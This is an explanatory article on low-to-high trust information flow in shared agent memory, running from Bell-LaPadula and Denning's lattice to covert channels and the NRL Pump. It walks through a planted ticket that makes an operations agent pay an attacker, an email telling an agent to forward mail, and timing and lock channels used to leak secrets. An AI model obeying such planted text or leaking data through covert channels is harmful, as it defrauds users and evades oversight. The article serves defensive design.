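# Information flow from low-trust to high-trust agents in shared memory

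## What does it mean for information to flow from low trust to high trust?

Information flows from low trust to high trust when a more trusted program, agent or person reads something that a less trusted one wrote. Computer scientists have studied such flows since the early 1970s, when the US Air Force worried about keeping secrets on mainframes that many people used at once. The best-known resulting model, Bell-LaPadula, lets more trusted parties read what less trusted ones wrote because this gives away no secrets, but it does not protect the reader from bad information. That gap matters more now that companies let AI agents (programs in which a language model decides which tools to use, and with what inputs) keep notes for one another.

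A company might run two such agents. The support agent reads public tickets, which anyone can submit, and writes short notes to a store that both agents share. The operations agent reads those notes and has access to payments and customer records. Suppose a ticket claims that a customer has changed banks and that the finance team has already approved a refund to the new account. The support agent writes, "Refund approved by finance, pay to new account." The operations agent finds the note while processing the day's refunds and pays the money to whoever wrote the ticket. That person didn't have to break into any system or see any secret.

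*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement. In its example, a customer-support agent updates a billing record, and the change affects a planning agent's schedule, an analytics dashboard, the routing of other work and an audit trail. Several parties act on that one write, some of them much later.

### Two meanings of "low trust"

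In the example, the support agent is the low writer and the operations agent is the high reader. "Low" can mean that the company has not cleared the agent to see secrets, which is a matter of confidentiality, or that the company does not rely on the agent to write correct things, which is a matter of integrity. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) illustrates the difference with a payroll system, where confidentiality prevents an employee from finding out the boss's salary and integrity prevents an employee from changing his or her own.

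The two kinds of trust are easy to confuse because military usage has one word for both. Young (2020), in *Policies and Channels*, a set of lecture slides on computer security, describes a clearance as the degree of trustworthiness to which someone has been vetted. That vetting is about discretion, so a colonel with a top-secret clearance may still be bad at arithmetic. Young also notes that Bell-LaPadula's rules allow a corporal with no clearance to overwrite the war plan, which he calls "an integrity problem".

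The refund note is like the corporal's war plan. It poses no secrecy risk, because it repeats the contents of a public ticket and the operations agent is allowed to see far more sensitive things. But its unreliability makes it dangerous, because an unknown outsider chose its contents and the operations agent can move money. By contrast, a salary list that the head of personnel has checked line by line is both very secret and very reliable.

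Recent work on agents sometimes still merges confidentiality and integrity. *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a protocol for agent systems, summarises lattice-based access control as two rules, under which a subject reads only at or below its own level and writes only at or above it. It claims that these rules stop leaks and also keep untrusted input away from high-assurance data. The rules do stop leaks, but it doesn't follow that they keep untrusted input out, because they let the operations agent read every untrusted note below it and let the support agent write upwards. Adding the integrity rules to the same scale doesn't help either. As Sandhu points out, a subject could then read and write only objects with exactly its own label, and nothing would move between levels. Confidentiality and integrity therefore need separate scales.

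### Subjects, objects, labels and policies

A *subject* is an active party, such as a running process or an agent. Sandhu distinguishes subjects from users, the people on whose behalf subjects run, and one user may run several subjects with different privileges. By the same reasoning, an agent that works for the finance director is not automatically as reliable as she is.

An *object* is a passive container of information. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, counts "files, segments, or even program variables" as objects, depending on the level of detail wanted. A shared memory is any set of objects that one subject can write and another can read. It may be a segment of working memory that two processes use, a directory of files, a database table, or the note store of a group of AI agents. It may also be a vector store, which keeps each passage with a list of numbers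 that represents its meaning and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's.

Each item stored in such a memory is an *entry*. For agents, an entry usually needs more than its text. *MAP-Graph* (2026), a design for memory that several agents share, gives each entry an identifier, its content, an owner, a setting for who may see it, references to its source and to the entries it came from, an optional trust label and other metadata. The extra fields matter because a relevance score computed from the text alone can't show who may read an entry or whether it derives from an untrusted one. The refund note would score very well on a search for "refund approvals" regardless of its source.

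Many agents in use have little of this. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge et al., 2026) observes that agents build their long-term memory from web pages, emails, documents and tool outputs, and later treat what they retrieve as trusted knowledge. The study leaves out stores that several users share, so the problem arises even in this simpler setting. In a shared store, the agent that retrieves the text may never have seen the web page or email it came from.

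A *label* is the pair of levels, confidentiality and integrity, attached to a subject or object. The confidentiality level describes how secret an object's data are, or how secret the data are that a subject may see. The integrity level describes how far one trusts an object's origin or a subject's conduct. A *security policy* is a statement of what the protection is supposed to achieve. According to *Security Policies*, by Anderson, Stajano and Lee, its sentences typically state which subjects may access which objects, and under which circumstances.

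Levels need not form a single ranking from low to high. *APPA* (2026), a control system for language-model agents, uses a label with two parts: the set of people who may read the data, and a position on a short trust scale, such as "suspicious" or "trusted". "Unknown" is kept off that scale, so if a tool returns data without a label, *APPA* records that the label is missing instead of placing the data somewhere between suspicious and trusted.

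### Denning's lattice

Ordinary access control governs who may open an object but not where its contents go next. In Sandhu's illustration, Tom lets Dick read a private file but wants to keep it from Harry. Dick can copy the file and, because he owns the copy, let Harry read it. This can happen even if Dick is loyal, because a text editor with hidden code in it could make the copy without his knowledge.

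Denning's answer was to restrict the flow itself. Her model has objects, processes that move information between them, a set of security classes (here, labels), a relation that defines which class may flow into which, and a way to combine two classes. Information flows from one class to another whenever information in the first affects a value in the second. This includes copying and what she calls implicit flow, where a value decides whether something happens. For example, if a note contains the words "suspected fraud" and the operations agent therefore withholds a payment, information has flowed from the note into the payment ledger, even though none of the note's words appear there.

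The *join* of two classes is the label for anything derived from both. Denning mentions a database with names in one class and salaries in another. The policy can treat a name-and-salary pair as its own case by labeling it with the join. She defines the join as the *least upper bound*, meaning that both classes may flow into it and it may flow into every class that both may flow into. A finite set of labels with an order, a join for every pair and a lowest element is a *lattice*.

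She argues that the structure follows from what flow means. If data may flow from A to B and from B to C, banning direct flow from A to C would be pointless, because the data could go through B. Similarly, if A and B may each flow into C, a program could copy them there one after the other and combine them, so their join must also be allowed to flow into C. The order doesn't require every two labels to be comparable. For example, medical data and salary data can each be barred from flowing into the other without either being more secret.

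Denning's examples are about secrecy, but the mathematics works for integrity once one turns the scale upside down. Secret data must not flow to public places, and untrusted data must not flow to trusted ones. With both scales side by side, the rule for a flow from label (C1, I1) to label (C2, I2) is:

*Data may flow from (C1, I1) to (C2, I2) only if C1 ≤ C2 and I1 ≥ I2.*

Data may move to places that are at least as secret and no more trusted. When each scale ranks its levels in a single order, the join of two labels takes the higher confidentiality level and the lower integrity level. *ClawMMU* (2026), a memory system for agents, applies the integrity rule by giving derived memory the lowest authority among its inputs.

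*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) shows that the rule also works with sets of people in place of levels. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then only Bob and Carol may read a text that draws on both. For integrity, the sets contain the people who could have written each document, and they grow when documents are combined. If the same two groups could have written the two documents, all four people could have influenced the text.

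### The four combinations

Two levels on each axis give four labels. Costa and colleagues use this small lattice for AI agents, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) uses the same two axes. The table below applies the rule to the company with the two agents. Each row is a source of data, and each column is a possible destination.

| From | Public, trusted | Secret, trusted | Public, untrusted | Secret, untrusted |
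|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, trusted (the published refund terms) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Secret, trusted (a customer record) | no: confidentiality | yes | no: confidentiality | yes |
| Public, untrusted (a ticket, or a note about it) | no: integrity | no: integrity | yes | yes |
| Secret, untrusted (a note that mixes a ticket with a customer record) | no: both | no: integrity | no: confidentiality | yes |

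Public, trusted data can go anywhere, while secret, untrusted data can go only to places with the same label, which puts that label at the top of the lattice. The high reader, the operations agent, is not at the top because it is secret and trusted. The support agent is public and untrusted. Neither agent's label is above the other's, so the full rule allows no flow between them. A customer record may not go down to the support agent because it is secret, and the refund note may not go up to the operations agent because it is untrusted. Sandhu likewise finds that the trusted, secret subject can neither read nor write the untrusted, public object. Without the integrity half of the rule, the upward flow is legal again.

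If the operations agent does read the note, anything it derives from both the note and the customer records it already holds gets the join of their labels, which is secret and untrusted. *AgentKernel* (2026), an operating-system design for agents, objects to labelling by session because joining the labels of everything an agent has touched makes the whole session "untrusted × secret" and leaves most of its memory unusable. It labels each entry separately instead. This keeps entries unrelated to the note usable, but it can't separate what a model has already mixed. Costa and colleagues label a model's output with the join of all its input labels because they have no precise way to trace which part of the input mattered, and they concede that this may be too cautious.

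### Three questions about one read

When the operations agent opens the refund note, the first question is whether the policy allows the read, which depends on how their labels compare. The policy allows it if confidentiality is the only scale, but not if integrity is also included.

The writer should also learn nothing from the read. Anderson and colleagues compare upward flow to a wiretap. The FBI may need to listen to a line that the local police are already tapping, perhaps unlawfully, and it should be able to see the police tap without the police detecting its own. Likewise, High can see Low's data without Low being able to tell whether High is looking. A note store can fail this test by showing every agent when an entry was last opened, which lets the support agent work out when operations is dealing with a particular customer. The labels on the note don't prevent this, and Denning's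 model deliberately excludes "covert" channels such as a process's effect on system load.

The last question is whether the reader can rely on what it read. A label records where an entry came from, and an entry from a trusted source can still be false. Costa and colleagues note that language models make mistakes even when all their data are trusted. They also show that a policy can handle this question separately from the first. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise some emails and send the summary to a manager, and one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the user's top email to an attacker. The agent may read that email, but while its text is in the agent's context, labelled untrusted, the policy blocks consequential actions such as sending mail to an outside address. The same policy would let the operations agent read the refund note but stop it from making a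 payment based on it.

It would also stop refunds to honest customers. Most people who write to a support desk about a refund are presumably owed one, and the company set up the shared store because operations needs to know what customers report.

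## What does Bell-LaPadula allow between a low writer and a high reader?

Because Bell-LaPadula has only confidentiality levels, it lets the operations agent read the refund note. It even lets the support agent write the note directly to a store that only operations can read.

D. Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed the model for the US Air Force at the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor, and described it in a series of reports dated 1973 to 1976. The work had begun by late 1972, when three Air Force officers, Schell, Downey and Popek, listed it in their working notes among the current projects that their ideas had influenced. The first volume, *Secure Computer Systems* (1973), described computer systems in general terms and defined "security" and "compromise" precisely. The second introduced the model's best-known rule, the star property, and the third refined it. A 1976 report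 applied the whole model to Multics, a time-sharing operating system. Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, described the purpose as analysing a design before anyone builds it.

### What a state contains

The model treats a computer as a machine that moves from one state to the next. McLean's *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* (1985) lists what a state contains. The set of current accesses consists of triples such as (operations agent, note store, read). The access matrix records the kinds of access each subject may have to each object. The level functions give every object one confidentiality level and every subject two. The state also includes a hierarchy of objects, which matters for Multics directories but not for the refund note.

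A subject's maximum level is its clearance. Its current level is the one it is working at now, which may be lower. The operations agent might work at public level while it drafts the published refund terms and move up to secret when it opens customer records. The third volume of *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974) added the current level partly so that the system could check each newly requested object with one comparison, instead of comparing it with everything the subject already had open.

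The reports define four kinds of access as combinations of observing an object and altering it. "Read" means observing only, "append" altering only, "write" both, and "execute" neither. Most later authors use "write" for any alteration, so "read-write" is a clearer name for the mode that allows both.

### The Trojan horse and the star property

The first rule is the *simple security property*. In the notation of Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, slightly shortened, it is:

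*If subject s has read or read-write access to object o, then clearance(s) ≥ level(o).*

This is the military rule for paper documents. It isn't enough for computers, because a program can contain hidden code, as the text editor does in Sandhu's illustration. Suppose the operations agent uses a plug-in to format reports, and the plug-in's developer has hidden such code in it. The plug-in runs with the agent's clearance, so it is allowed to read the customer records. It copies them into the public note store, where the developer's accomplice reads them. The records leak even though nobody has read anything above their clearance.

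Programmers call such a plug-in a Trojan horse. Rushby quotes Bell and LaPadula's explanation from 1976. Their model protects containers of information and not the information itself, so a malicious program could move secrets into "an information container labeled at a lower level than the information itself". The *star property* is meant to prevent this. It applies to every subject that the system's designers haven't designated as trusted, and it has a separate condition for each mode:

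- *Read: current(s) ≥ level(o).*
- *Append: level(o) ≥ current(s).*
- *Read-write: level(o) = current(s).*

The plug-in can't get append or read-write access to the public store while it works at secret level. The star property also blocks accidental leaks, such as a bug that sends a customer record to the wrong file. Because a subject's current level never exceeds its clearance, any subject that satisfies the star property also satisfies simple security. Simple security therefore adds a restriction only for trusted subjects.

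Both rules apply to programs, not people. Purdue University's *Data Security and Privacy* lecture slides explain that an organisation has to trust its cleared staff not to repeat secrets outside the computer, but it can't extend that trust to every program they run. No access rule can stop a finance director who has seen the salary list from describing it to a journalist. She can also write a public memo, as long as she does it in a session at public level, where none of her programs can open the list.

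### Reading down and appending up

Low data can reach the operations agent in two ways. In the first, the support agent writes its note to a public store, and the operations agent reads down from secret level. In the second, the support agent appends its note to a secret-level queue of refund cases, which it can't read, and the operations agent reads the note at its own level. The table shows how the star property applies to both stores.

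| Mode | Condition | Support agent (public) on the secret queue | Operations agent (secret) on the public store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | current(s) ≥ level(o) | no | yes |
| Append | level(o) ≥ current(s) | yes | no |
| Read-write | level(o) = current(s) | no | no |

The two "yes" cells are the two upward routes, and they leave the note with different labels. A note in the public store still has a public label when the operations agent reads it. A note in the secret queue has the same label as a customer record, although its text came from a ticket that anyone could have submitted.

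### Blind writes

An append to the secret queue is a blind write, because the support agent can't see the result. Append means altering an object without observing it, which includes overwriting as well as adding a line at the bottom. In Rushby's account of what the hardware must enforce, an altered object's new value may depend only on objects that the subject may observe. Taken literally, this rule allows the support agent to replace the whole queue but not to add a line to it, because the resulting queue would depend on the existing lines, which the agent may not observe.

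Even in a system that only allows additions, a faulty support agent could post the same case ten thousand times and bury the genuine ones, and the agent would have no way to notice. The system could return an error such as "queue full", but then a low subject would learn something about a high object, which opens a covert channel.

Many systems therefore let a subject write only at its own level. Under that restriction, the support agent can't write to the secret queue, so the operations agent has to read the public store instead.

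Whether the Bell-LaPadula model itself allows "writing up" depends on whether the write also gives read access. Under the rules in Bell's third volume, a subject can get append access to objects at or above its current level, but read-write access only to objects at that level. Rushby and McLean give the same conditions. The Purdue slides reduce the modes to reading and writing, and let a subject write at or above its current level. An earlier form of the star property had no current level and compared objects directly. Anything a subject altered had to be at least as secret as everything it was observing, so a low subject could also alter a high object. All these versions let a low subject write to a high object without reading it, and the ones with a separate read-write mode forbid read-write access to that object. The own-level restriction forbids both. Every version allows reading down.

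### Labels that change

Both properties are conditions on a single state, but information can leak over a sequence of states. In an example from the Purdue slides, a subject reads a high object, closes it, lowers its current level and writes to a low object. The operations agent could do the same by reading a customer record and later writing to the public note store, and every state along the way would satisfy both properties. The remedy in the slides is to stop a subject from lowering its current level below the highest level it has read.

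McLean (1987) argues in *Reasoning About Security Models* that the rules fit programs poorly whether or not they retain what they read after closing a file. The star property is stricter than necessary for a program that retains nothing, and letting a program lower its level freely is dangerous if it retains what it read. The second case clearly includes an AI agent that keeps what it has read in its context.

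The principle that labels stay fixed is called *tranquility*. Bell's 1988 paper distinguishes a strong form, in which an object's level never changes after the initial state, from a weak form, in which it changes only when an authorised subject explicitly requests it. Under the 1976 report's rule for such requests, as Rushby restates it, an untrusted subject may raise an object's level up to the subject's own current level but may never lower it, and the change must not make any existing access break the rules.

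This gives low data another way to reach a high reader. The operations agent can relabel the refund note as secret if the support agent doesn't have it open. Nobody needs to check the note first, and the new label means only that fewer subjects may read it.

### Trusted subjects

The star property also blocks messages the company wants to send. After the operations agent pays a refund, it can't post "refund paid" in the public store while it is working at secret level. A small program could copy that one fact from the payment ledger and publish it, but this is declassification, which the star property forbids to ordinary subjects.

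Bell's third volume exempts *trusted subjects* from the star property, but not from simple security. The earlier volume had assumed that no subject could be relied on to keep information of different levels apart. Bell dropped that assumption, but required someone to show first that the subject would not cause the leaks the star property was meant to stop. He recalled in 1988 that the idea came out of difficulties with a MITRE prototype of a secure Unix system.

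"Trusted" here means only that the company relies on the publishing program not to leak secrets. The program may still accept everything it reads without checking it, and if the ledger is wrong, the program will publish the error.

Trusted subjects also make changing labels more dangerous. Rushby describes a flaw that Taylor had pointed out in 1984. Suppose a trusted program is copying one public file to another when a second subject raises the source file to secret and puts secret material into it. The trusted program carries on and copies the secrets into the public file. If an ordinary program had been making the copy, the system would have refused the relabelling because it broke the star property, but trusted programs are exempt from that property. The program's designers could easily have overlooked that a label might change during a copy. Rushby's fix is to refuse any change to the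 level of an object that someone has open.

### System Z

Bell and LaPadula proved the Basic Security Theorem, which is roughly that if a system starts in a secure state and no step adds or keeps an access that breaks the rules, then every state it reaches is secure. McLean showed in a 1985 paper that the theorem is not evidence that the model defines security correctly, as some people had thought. He reversed the star property, so that subjects could copy secrets into unclassified files (his example is the *Washington Post*), and proved the same theorem for the result. The proof works for almost any property of states because it is an induction over the steps. McLean adds that Bell and LaPadula seem to have wanted only to show that security could be checked one step at a time.

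In his 1987 paper, McLean challenges Bell-LaPadula's definition of security with an imaginary system called System Z. It starts in a secure state and has one kind of action. Whenever a subject requests any access to an object, the system downgrades every subject and object to the lowest level, enters the permission in the access matrix and grants the access. Every state is secure by the model's definition, since no access can go up or down when only one level is in use, yet any subject can read any object.

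McLean concluded that a definition of security must restrict the steps between states as well as the states themselves. In his version, a step may change accesses or levels but not both, and a change of level must leave existing accesses within the rules. He wasn't satisfied with this either, because a subject with nothing open could still have its clearance raised, which he said "can obviously lead to security breeches".

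In 1986, some readers of an Arpanet computer security forum responded to System Z with "Who cares?". Others replied that the model implicitly included tranquility, or that the Multics rules were part of it. McLean rejected both defences. He wrote that the 1976 report doesn't mention tranquility and that one of its rules violates it. Bell and LaPadula had also presented the Multics rules as "one specific solution", not as part of the definition. Practitioners evidently read the report differently, since *Multics Security Model*, a design document that cites it, refers to a "tranquility axiom of model".

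Bell replied in 1988 that the first volume did contain the tranquility principle, and that a designer who wanted to exclude System Z could add it back. He mainly argued that the model was never presented as capturing everything people mean by security. He also thought a mass downgrade could be useful. For example, a portable military computer might overwrite all its files when capture is imminent and then relabel the empty files as unclassified.

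That example supports Bell less than it appears to. The relabelling is safe only because the computer overwrites the files first, and Bell concedes that the model doesn't represent the overwriting. A computer that relabelled the files without overwriting them would also satisfy the definition. Bell and McLean agree that System Z meets the definition, but disagree about whether that is a fault in the model or a limit on its scope. Either way, the designers of a shared memory can't rely on the two properties to make relabelling safe, and need a separate rule about who may change a label and when.

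### Should the high reader believe the note?

The model's level checks compare only labels, so they would all come out the same if the refund note had read "Refund refused, suspected fraud". Bell's 1988 paper lists everything that the model's definition of security covers: reading above one's clearance, the need to know, and the flow of information into objects of too low a level. The list doesn't include whether the information is true. The Purdue slides note that the model "does not deal with integrity at all", and use Biba's model, which reverses the rules, for integrity.

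The company could use the access matrix to stop the operations agent from reading the note, but a matrix entry applies to a whole object. If the note store is one object, blocking access to it also blocks the honest refund requests. If each note is its own object, someone has to decide which notes the agent may read, and the levels can't be used to distinguish between them because every note is public.

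A high confidentiality level is not a sign of quality, because the higher an object's level, the more subjects could have written to it. Trusted subjects aside, only subjects working at public level may alter a public object, while subjects at every level up to secret may append to a secret one.

The star property also makes a doubtful note harder to check. The operations agent can compare the note with the customer's record, which the support agent can't read. But if the two don't match, it can't ask the support agent where the approval came from, because the question would be a write from secret to public. To ask, it would have to either close the record and drop to public level or send the question through a trusted subject.

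## How can a high reader leak information back to a low writer?

A high reader leaks information if the low writer can notice any effect of the read. When the operations agent reads the public note store, the support agent may have to wait or may get a different error message. Either effect can reveal a secret to the support agent, even though every access obeys Bell-LaPadula's rules.

Someone usually has to arrange such a leak. The Trojan horse in the operations agent's plug-in, for example, can't copy customer records into the public store, so it has to find another way to signal their contents to an accomplice's program at public level. Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, describe this pairing of Trojan horses, in which one feeds secret data into the channel and one reconstructs it at the other end. They add that a Trojan horse introduced at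 a low level can usually run at higher levels too, because blocking this would make legitimate software inconvenient to install.

### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives private data to a service, a program written by someone else. The confinement problem is to ensure that the service passes the data to nobody but the customer, and in particular not to the service's owner. Lampson pointed out that a leak generally leaves no sign, whereas a service that does its job badly leaves wrong outputs as evidence.

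Some of the leaks on his list are obvious, such as the service writing the data into a file in its owner's directory. Less obviously, the service can encode a few bits in its bill, which its owner has to receive. It can also switch between heavy computing and heavy disk use, so that another program can detect the changes in the machine's speed.

Lampson reserved the term "covert channel" for cases like the last one, in which the mechanism isn't meant to carry information. Later authors use it more broadly and distinguish two kinds. Blaustein, Jajodia and colleagues (1996, *NCSC Technical Report*) define a *storage channel* as one in which the high side changes something stored and the low side can detect the change. In a *timing channel*, the high side changes how long something takes.

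One of Lampson's examples, which he credits to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories, needs only permission to read down. Some systems refuse to open a file for writing while another program has it open for reading. The plug-in can send a signal without writing anything, by opening a public file to mean 1 and closing it to mean 0. The accomplice's program tries to open the same file for writing and gets an error if the value is 1. The programs can pass a stream of bits using three such files, one for the data and two to mark when a bit is ready and when it has arrived.

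If someone tries to write to a file that a confined program is reading, Lampson's remedy is to let the program continue with a copy, so that the writer gets no indication that anyone was reading. Finding every such channel is harder, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could do it for a system of even moderate complexity. For channels like system load, he proposed that the customer specify the service's effect on the load and that the operating system enforce it, if necessary by slowing the service or generating pointless disk activity. Because enforcement may take substantial resources, he also suggested merely limiting how much information can get through.

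Steven Lipner addressed this problem in 1975. According to Purdue University lecture slides on his paper, the star property supposedly deals with storage channels if the designers identify every object. A file's lock counts as an object because the plug-in's read changes it and the accomplice can observe the change. To close the timing channels, a system would need to give each subject a virtual clock that depends only on its own activity, but the user could still check the real time on a wall clock. Lipner concluded that closing these channels would degrade performance unreasonably.

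### Noninterference

The star property protects only the objects that designers have thought to label. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) proposed a condition that doesn't depend on a list of objects. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see.

They model a system as a machine that receives commands from its users and shows each user an output. Let *w* be any sequence of commands from the start, and let *out(w, u)* be what user *u* sees after it. Let *purge(w)* be the same sequence without the commands that came from group G. In slightly simplified notation, their condition is:

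*G does not interfere with G′ if out(w, u) = out(purge(w), u) for every sequence w and every user u in G′.*

For multilevel security, the condition must hold whenever G contains everyone at or above some level and G′ contains everyone at or below a lower one. The company could imagine running the note store twice, once with the operations agent's commands and once without them. The store violates the condition if the support agent can see any difference. The plug-in's file signal violates it because the accomplice gets an error in only one of the runs. Goguen and Meseguer call a group that passes the test "invisible" because its members can see without being seen. For integrity, the condition is that changing what low-integrity subjects do must not change anything high-integrity subjects observe.

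In their definition, Goguen and Meseguer assume that the output function covers everything the system gives to a user. If a designer includes error messages in the outputs but leaves out response times, a system can satisfy the definition and still have a timing channel.

The basic condition also rules out useful behavior, such as acknowledging a message. If the operations agent sends an acknowledgement, that acknowledgement would be missing from the run without the agent's commands, so the store fails the condition. Goguen and Meseguer allow for this by letting a policy name a set of commands as the only channel between two groups. They preferred this to exempting trusted programs from the policy, which they thought unnecessarily dangerous because an exempt program could do anything. The company could use such a policy to permit only acknowledgements, but the plug-in could still choose when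 to send them.

### Read locks and version counters

Databases use locks to keep readers from seeing half-finished updates. Suppose the support agent is correcting both the amount and the account number in a note while the operations agent reads it. Without a lock, the operations agent might get the new amount with the old account number. A read lock makes the writer wait until the reader has finished.

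When a high reader locks an item, a low writer may have to wait to write to it, and that wait can leak information. *Orange Locking*, by McDermott and Jajodia, describes how a Trojan horse can exploit this in a high *transaction*, a group of database operations that takes effect completely or not at all. The Trojan horse and a low accomplice agree on an item in advance. The Trojan horse sets and releases a read lock on the item, and the accomplice tries to write to it and notes whether the system delays the write.

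The remedy is to let the writer proceed and make the reader handle any conflict. Reed and Kanodia (1977) proposed one way to do this in *Synchronization with Eventcounts and Sequencers*. An *eventcount* is a counter that can only go up, and a *sequencer* hands out numbers that put events in order. Advancing an eventcount or taking a number can send information to other programs. Reading an eventcount, or waiting for it to reach a value, can only receive information. A high reader is therefore allowed only to read and wait.

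A note store with one writer needs two counters. The support agent advances the first before it changes a note and the second after it finishes. The operations agent waits until the counters are equal, copies the note and then checks the first counter again. If both counters were at 41 before the copy and the first is still at 41, no write began in the meantime and the copy is good. If the first has moved to 42, the operations agent discards the copy and starts again. The support agent never waits for the operations agent, and nothing it sees depends on whether anyone is reading.

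The drawback is that the operations agent may never get a clean copy if the support agent changes the note often enough. This problem is known as *starvation*, and McDermott and Jajodia's first method has it too. They thought deliberate starvation was of no practical concern because an attacker could do more damage by exhausting the system's resources. That is reasonable for a system with no limits on resource use. But if the company limits how much the support agent can store, it should also limit how often the agent can change a note, since anyone who submits a ticket can cause it to write.

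Counters also don't help when a decision depends on several notes. Each copy may be clean, but the support agent may change both the approval and the account number after the operations agent has copied one but not the other. McDermott and Jajodia therefore point out that Reed and Kanodia's mechanism can't guarantee *serializability*, which means that the outcome is one the transactions could have produced by running one after another.

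Orange locking provides that guarantee. In its optimistic form, a high transaction first copies all the low items it needs into a private workspace, using read locks. If a low transaction wants to write to one of them, the system allows the write at once and turns the high transaction's lock "orange", which marks the copy as suspect. If any lock turns orange before the copying is finished, the high transaction releases its locks and starts copying again. A more conservative form rereads the affected items instead of restarting the whole transaction. McDermott and Jajodia claim only that the algorithm itself creates no channel, and warn that an implementation may still contain one.

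Ammann and Jajodia's *An Efficient Multiversion Algorithm For Secure Servicing Of Transaction Reads* describes a way to avoid both covert channels and starvation by keeping up to three versions of a changed item. Each version shows the item as it stood at the end of a set period, so the reader doesn't have to compete with the writer for the latest one. But the version it reads may be out of date, so the operations agent could pay a refund that the support agent had just withdrawn.

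### Name collisions

Suppose the operations agent has opened a secret fraud investigation under a customer's case number, and the support agent tries to create a public entry with the same number. If the store replies that the number is already in use, the support agent can infer that a secret entry exists. The plug-in could create and delete secret entries to send one bit after another. If the store instead lets the new entry overwrite the secret one, the support agent's blind write destroys the investigation record.

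Blaustein and colleagues show that the reverse case, in which a high user tries to change a low entry, is no easier. Allowing the change would be a write from high to low, and always refusing it would be impractical. The database could make the change and raise the entry's level, but the entry would then disappear from low users' view, which would also send them a signal.

Their solution is *polyinstantiation*, storing several entries with the same name at different levels. The label becomes part of each entry's identifier, so the support agent can create its public entry without changing the secret one or learning that it exists. This fits an example of noninterference from Goguen and Meseguer. If a file didn't exist at the start, and other users' commands on it must not affect a given user, the system must always report to that user that the file doesn't exist, even after someone has created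 it.

Blaustein and colleagues illustrate polyinstantiation with a fanciful flight record:

| Flight | Origin | Destination | Cargo | Level of the cargo entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 007 | Roswell | Area 51 | Weather balloon debris | secret |
| 007 | Roswell | Area 51 | Alien spacecraft debris | top secret |

The ground crew has only secret clearance but may watch the loading, and a blank cargo field would make them curious. The entry at the secret level is therefore a cover story. Someone with top-secret clearance sees both entries and can tell which one is true if they know about the cover story.

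The refund case has no such simple solution. The public entry may read "approved" while the secret one reads "suspected fraud". The secret entry could be correct, or it could be months old and the customer has since proved who they are. Blaustein and colleagues note that sometimes no single entry has all the correct values, and that a database can't enforce integrity across levels if it strictly enforces confidentiality. The company can avoid accidental collisions if the store assigns random identifiers, but this doesn't work when an identifier has to match something in the outside world, such as a flight number.

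### Acknowledgements and their capacity

When the support agent appends a case to the secret queue, it needs to know whether the case arrived so it can resend it if necessary. The acknowledgement has to come from the high side. Even if the text is always "received", the plug-in can leak information to the agent by choosing when to send it.

A one-way link removes this channel because it has no return path. For example, the company could connect the two sides with an optical fibre that has a transmitter at the low end and only a receiver at the high end. But if the receiver is switched off or its queue is full, the refund case is lost and the support agent doesn't know. Sending every case several times makes a loss less likely, but the support agent still can't confirm delivery.

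If the company keeps acknowledgements, it can calculate how much they could leak. Suppose that the high side can make each acknowledgement take either one or two time units and that nothing else affects the timing. Let N(t) be the number of different sequences of delays that last exactly t units. Every sequence ends with a delay of one unit or two, so N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2). The *capacity* C is the number of bits per time unit that the sequences can carry in the long run, which means that N(t) grows roughly like 2^(Ct). Substituting this and dividing by 2^(Ct) gives:

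*2^(−C) + 2^(−2C) = 1.*

Substituting x for 2^(−C) gives x + x² = 1, so x is about 0.618 and C is log₂((1 + √5)/2), or about 0.69 bits per unit of time. *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel* (Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang, 1996) gives the same figure for a processor that serves low and high programs in turn. A low job there takes one unit if no high job is waiting and two units if one is.

If the unit is a millisecond, the channel carries about 694 bits per second. At eight bits per character, the plug-in could leak a 1,000-character customer record in under 12 seconds.

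Other traffic makes the channel less reliable, because honest programs at secret level may delay an acknowledgement that the plug-in meant to send quickly. The accomplice then sees a delay of two units instead of one. Moskowitz and colleagues call this a *timed Z-channel* and show how to find its capacity by solving an equation with three terms. If honest traffic lengthens half of the one-unit delays, for instance, the equation is 2^(−C)/4 + 2^(−2C) = 1, and the capacity falls to about 0.18 bits per unit. They also note that in a noiseless channel, using more than two delays can greatly increase the capacity.

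Another example uses an upward message as the signal. Three computers, at low, medium and high levels, are connected in a ring and pass around a token that lets its holder send. If nobody sends anything, the token returns to the low computer after three steps. If the medium computer sends a message to the high one, the token takes six steps. Bell-LaPadula allows that message, and the low computer can receive a bit just by timing the token.

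### The NRL Pump

The Pump, which the US Naval Research Laboratory developed, keeps acknowledgements but makes their timing harder to use. Moskowitz and Kang first built it for SINTRA, a database project that needed to copy data reliably from a low system to a high one. It sits between the two systems and works as follows:

1. The low system sends a message to the Pump, which stores it in a buffer.
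2. The high system takes messages from the buffer when it is ready and acknowledges them to the Pump.
3. The Pump measures how long the high system takes to accept each message and keeps a moving average of recent times.
4. The Pump acknowledges the low system's message after a random delay, whose average length follows the moving average.

With the buffer in place, the high system no longer answers the low system directly. The moving average slows the low system down when the high system falls behind, which helps keep the buffer from filling up. The random delay hides small changes in the average. Suppose the last ten messages took 4 milliseconds each and the plug-in makes the next one take 14. A ten-message average then rises from 4 to 5 milliseconds. If the random delays typically vary by several milliseconds, the accomplice can't reliably detect the change from a few acknowledgements.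 To send even one bit, the plug-in has to slow down many messages in a row.

The channel is therefore slower but still open. *Systems and methods for providing increased computer security*, a patent application for a similar link between networks, identifies changes in the moving average as the remaining path for information. The Pump could close that path by always waiting as long as the slowest case requires, but then every message would be slow.

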